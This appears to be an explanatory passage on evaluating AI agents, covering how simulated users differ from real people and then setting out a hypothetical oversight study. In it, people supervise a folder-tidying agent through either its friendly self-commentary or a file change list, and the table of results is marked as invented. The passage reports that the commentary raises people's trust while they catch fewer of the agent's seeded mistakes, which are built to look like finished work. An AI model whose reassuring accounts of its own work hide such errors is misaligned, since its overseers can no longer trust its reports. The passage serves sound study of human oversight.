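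Simulated users tended to stay polite when the agent made mistakes and to give all the relevant details at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Telling a model to behave more like a person didn't reliably help. One such prompt made some habits more realistic but lowered the model's overall resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The tasks' automatic check was also a poor substitute for people's opinions. People considered 71% of the runs that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of the runs that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. But people can also misjudge a run. A customer can judge whether a conversation resolved the problem but can't see whether the agent changed the correct database record. Comparing the two judgements can reveal mistakes in either.

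Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the user. When they changed only that model, the rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

The researchers then had people try 18 of the retail tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people. Chance may explain some of the improvement on the hardest tasks, because the researchers chose them after only five simulated runs of each, but it is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

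Simulated results also matched some groups of users less closely than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were further from those for the African American Vernacular English speakers. A test with one simulated user would not have shown the difference between the groups.

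The problem also occurs outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between how real users and 24 simulated users behave on coding and writing tasks.

Simulated users can still help find problems. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao and colleagues sorted failures into 26 types and found that the types common in simulated sessions tended to be common in real ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the same kind of agent finished all its travel plans with real people, who made sure the work got done, and 73.5% with simulated users, who were limited to 30 steps. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

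### A test plan for the Alder agent

Suppose a company has to choose between two displays for an agent like Alder, which tidies folders. The *commentary* is the agent's own account of its work, written in short, friendly sentences. The *change list* uses file records to show how many files the agent has moved, renamed or deleted, and names each deleted file.

The company recruits 40 people to supervise the agent on 12 folders each, six with the commentary and six with the change list. Half the participants see the commentary first. Before each task, they read on a card exactly what the folder's owner wants, such as "archive old drafts, but leave anything with the lawyer's comments". The agent receives only the instruction "tidy the folder". Participants also have emails to answer, so watching the agent takes time away from that work.

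With each display, the agent follows the owner's wishes on four folders and misreads those wishes on two. For example, it might delete drafts it should have archived, or treat the final March budget as a draft. The misreadings should look like finished work, because people notice crashes and loops too easily. Each misreading should appear equally often with both displays, so that neither display does better only because its mistakes were more obvious. All the files are copies, so a missed mistake does no harm.

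For each display, the company records how many misreadings participants catch before accepting the result, how often they stop or reject correct work by mistake, how long they spend supervising, and how much they say they trust the agent. It can also pause the agent before its first change and ask participants what will happen next, but it should do this on extra folders because the question may make people more careful. Simulated users can help check beforehand that the software runs properly, but they can't show how many mistakes people will catch.

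The results below are invented.

| Invented results | Commentary | Change list |
|---|---|---|
| Misreadings caught | 36 of 80 (45%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| False alarms on correct work | 8 of 160 (5%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| Supervision time per folder | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Stated trust (1–7) | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Preferred this display | 28 people | 12 people |

People prefer the commentary, but they trust the agent more and catch fewer mistakes with the commentary than with the other display. The agent was equally reliable with both displays, so the higher trust doesn't reflect better work. To choose between the displays, the company has to estimate how much harm a missed mistake would do.

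The agent misread a third of the folders in the test, far more than it should in real use. If the real rate is 5%, people using the change list would catch 1.25 more misreadings per 100 folders than people using the commentary, but they would spend 33 more minutes supervising and raise 4.75 more false alarms. If each false alarm wastes two minutes, the change list would take about 43 more minutes in total. It is therefore worth using if each missed misreading would waste more than 43/1.25, or about 34 minutes.

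If the agent can only archive files, and undoing a mistake takes five minutes, the company should choose the commentary. If the agent can permanently delete work that would take 500 minutes to rewrite, the company should choose the change list. With only 80 misreadings per display, the true difference in catch rates could plausibly be from 10 to 40 percentage points. The break-even repair time would then be between about 21 and 86 minutes, so both decisions would stay the same.

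The assumed rate of misreadings matters more. If the company used the test's rate of one in three, the break-even point would be only 4.8 minutes, and the change list would seem worthwhile even for archiving. If the agent misread only 1% of folders, the break-even point would be nearly three hours. People may also become less watchful when mistakes are rare, so both catch rates could be lower in real use.

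The participants' preference still matters, because users may hide a display they dislike. If they hid the change list on 36% of folders and caught no misreadings in those, they would catch no more overall with the list than with the commentary. The company should check how often people keep the list open after the first few weeks. It could also add a sentence or two of commentary above the list and rerun the test with new participants.
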